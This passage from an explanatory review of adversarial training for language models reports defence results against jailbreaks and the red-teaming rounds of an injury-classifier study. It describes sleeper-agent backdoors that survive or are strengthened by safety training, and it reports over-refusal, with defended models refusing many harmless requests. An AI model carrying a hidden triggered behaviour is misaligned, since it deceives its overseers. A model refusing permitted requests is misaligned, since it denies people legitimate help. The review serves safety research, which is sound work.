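| Mistral | ReFAT | 12.1 | 22.3 | 3.6% | 47.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral | Deep-Refusal | 11.9 | 22.0 | 3.9% | 47.0% | 57.0% |
| Mistral | DAT | 10.9 | 21.4 | 3.3% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Mistral | Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 48.5% | 57.3% |

The results on the code attack support Chen and colleagues' diagnosis. The older methods barely reduced the attack's harmfulness, while the target-free method cut it by nearly two thirds or more. On Llama, this attack accounts for about three quarters of the target-free method's lead over DAT. On Qwen and Mistral, the most harmful remaining attack used another language model to keep revising the prompt.

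Every method at least doubled over-refusal on Qwen and Mistral, and even the best one nearly doubled it on Llama. With targeted latent training on Llama, Chen and colleagues' model refused 38.4% of harmless requests, while Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 99.8%. Much of the difference probably comes from the requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, while Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, whose requests were chosen for content close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Training for the target-free method also included 1,000 other OR-Bench requests, so its over-refusal could be higher on borderline requests from another source.

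Another experiment on Qwen tested whether variety caused the improvement. Training against the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as using all 512, and both did better than a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number, but they don't report a run with 64 similar directions, which would be the natural comparison. They acknowledge that adding fixed directions to activations explores only a limited region around those activations, and that real jailbreaks probably produce more complicated changes.

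### Do fixes carry over to failures nobody found?

Developers hope that training on the failures they find will also prevent the ones they don't. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a system that continues stories. A language model reads three sentences and writes a fourth, and a classifier is meant to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. The researchers treated every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe, to imitate settings where even one mistake is unacceptable.

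They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the resulting examples. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier accepted as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. These attacks had no perturbation limit, unlike attacks on images. People checked whether each text described an injury. They trained every version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled texts, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples rather than their number.

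Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the three rounds. Much of this low miss rate came from a cautious threshold. The classifier rejected any text it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, including about a quarter of harmless continuations. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

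Two misses are too few to show whether the classifier improved, since the true miss rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Even at the measured rate, the classifier would miss about 800 of every million injuries.

The time that contractors needed to find a new failure is more informative:

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
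| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

New failures took about twice as long to find and tended to be less severe, with more implied or indirect injuries. This is some evidence that the fixes carried over to new examples. But the contractors used the same kinds of attack as in training, and one person with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour.

Casper and colleagues later used the same data to compare latent training with embedding attacks. Latent training did only about 1% better on human-written attacks that were not used in training for either method.

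### Hidden behaviours that survive training

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models they called sleeper agents. They designed one to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could suppress the harmful behaviour on the prompts used in training while leaving the backdoor intact. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this training could also strengthen the backdoor.

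The training objective allows this. When the adversary finds prompts that produce the harmful behaviour without the trigger, the learner can lower its loss either by removing the behaviour or by making the model respond only to the exact trigger. Both changes stop the harm on those prompts, so the loss does not favour removing the behaviour. A model that has learned the trigger more precisely can then look safe to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Casper and colleagues observed a similar effect in a language model with planted trojans, where some settings of both embedding attacks and latent attacks made the trojans easier to trigger.

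The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model's safe behaviour on the adversary's prompts is weak evidence that a hidden behaviour has gone. It doesn't measure how often such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately.

Sheshadri and colleagues proposed targeted latent training as a solution, because an adversary that perturbs activations may be able to set off the behaviour without knowing the trigger. They tested it on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For the four backdoors with complete figures, scores with the trigger present ranged from −12.9 to −4.6 before training. Ordinary training on preferred answers brought them to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding latent attacks raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. On the fifth model,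 ordinary training made the backdoor stronger. Latent training had little effect on answers without the trigger and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point.

This is a substantial improvement over training on prompts alone, but it has not been shown to solve the sleeper agent problem. The experiments did not use Hubinger and colleagues' models, and all the models tested had fewer than 10 billion weights. The adversary also had examples of harmful text to aim for, whereas a developer who doesn't know the trigger may not know what the hidden behaviour looks like either. If a model secretly wrote insecure software, for instance, an adversary that aimed for violent or abusive answers might never trigger that behaviour.

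Another of their experiments suggests that latent training suppresses some abilities without fully removing them. They trained a model to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then briefly retrained it on two examples of the forgotten material. The retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost test performance after ordinary forgetting methods and 59.9% when those methods included latent attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not yet confirm, the idea that latent training removes the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour.
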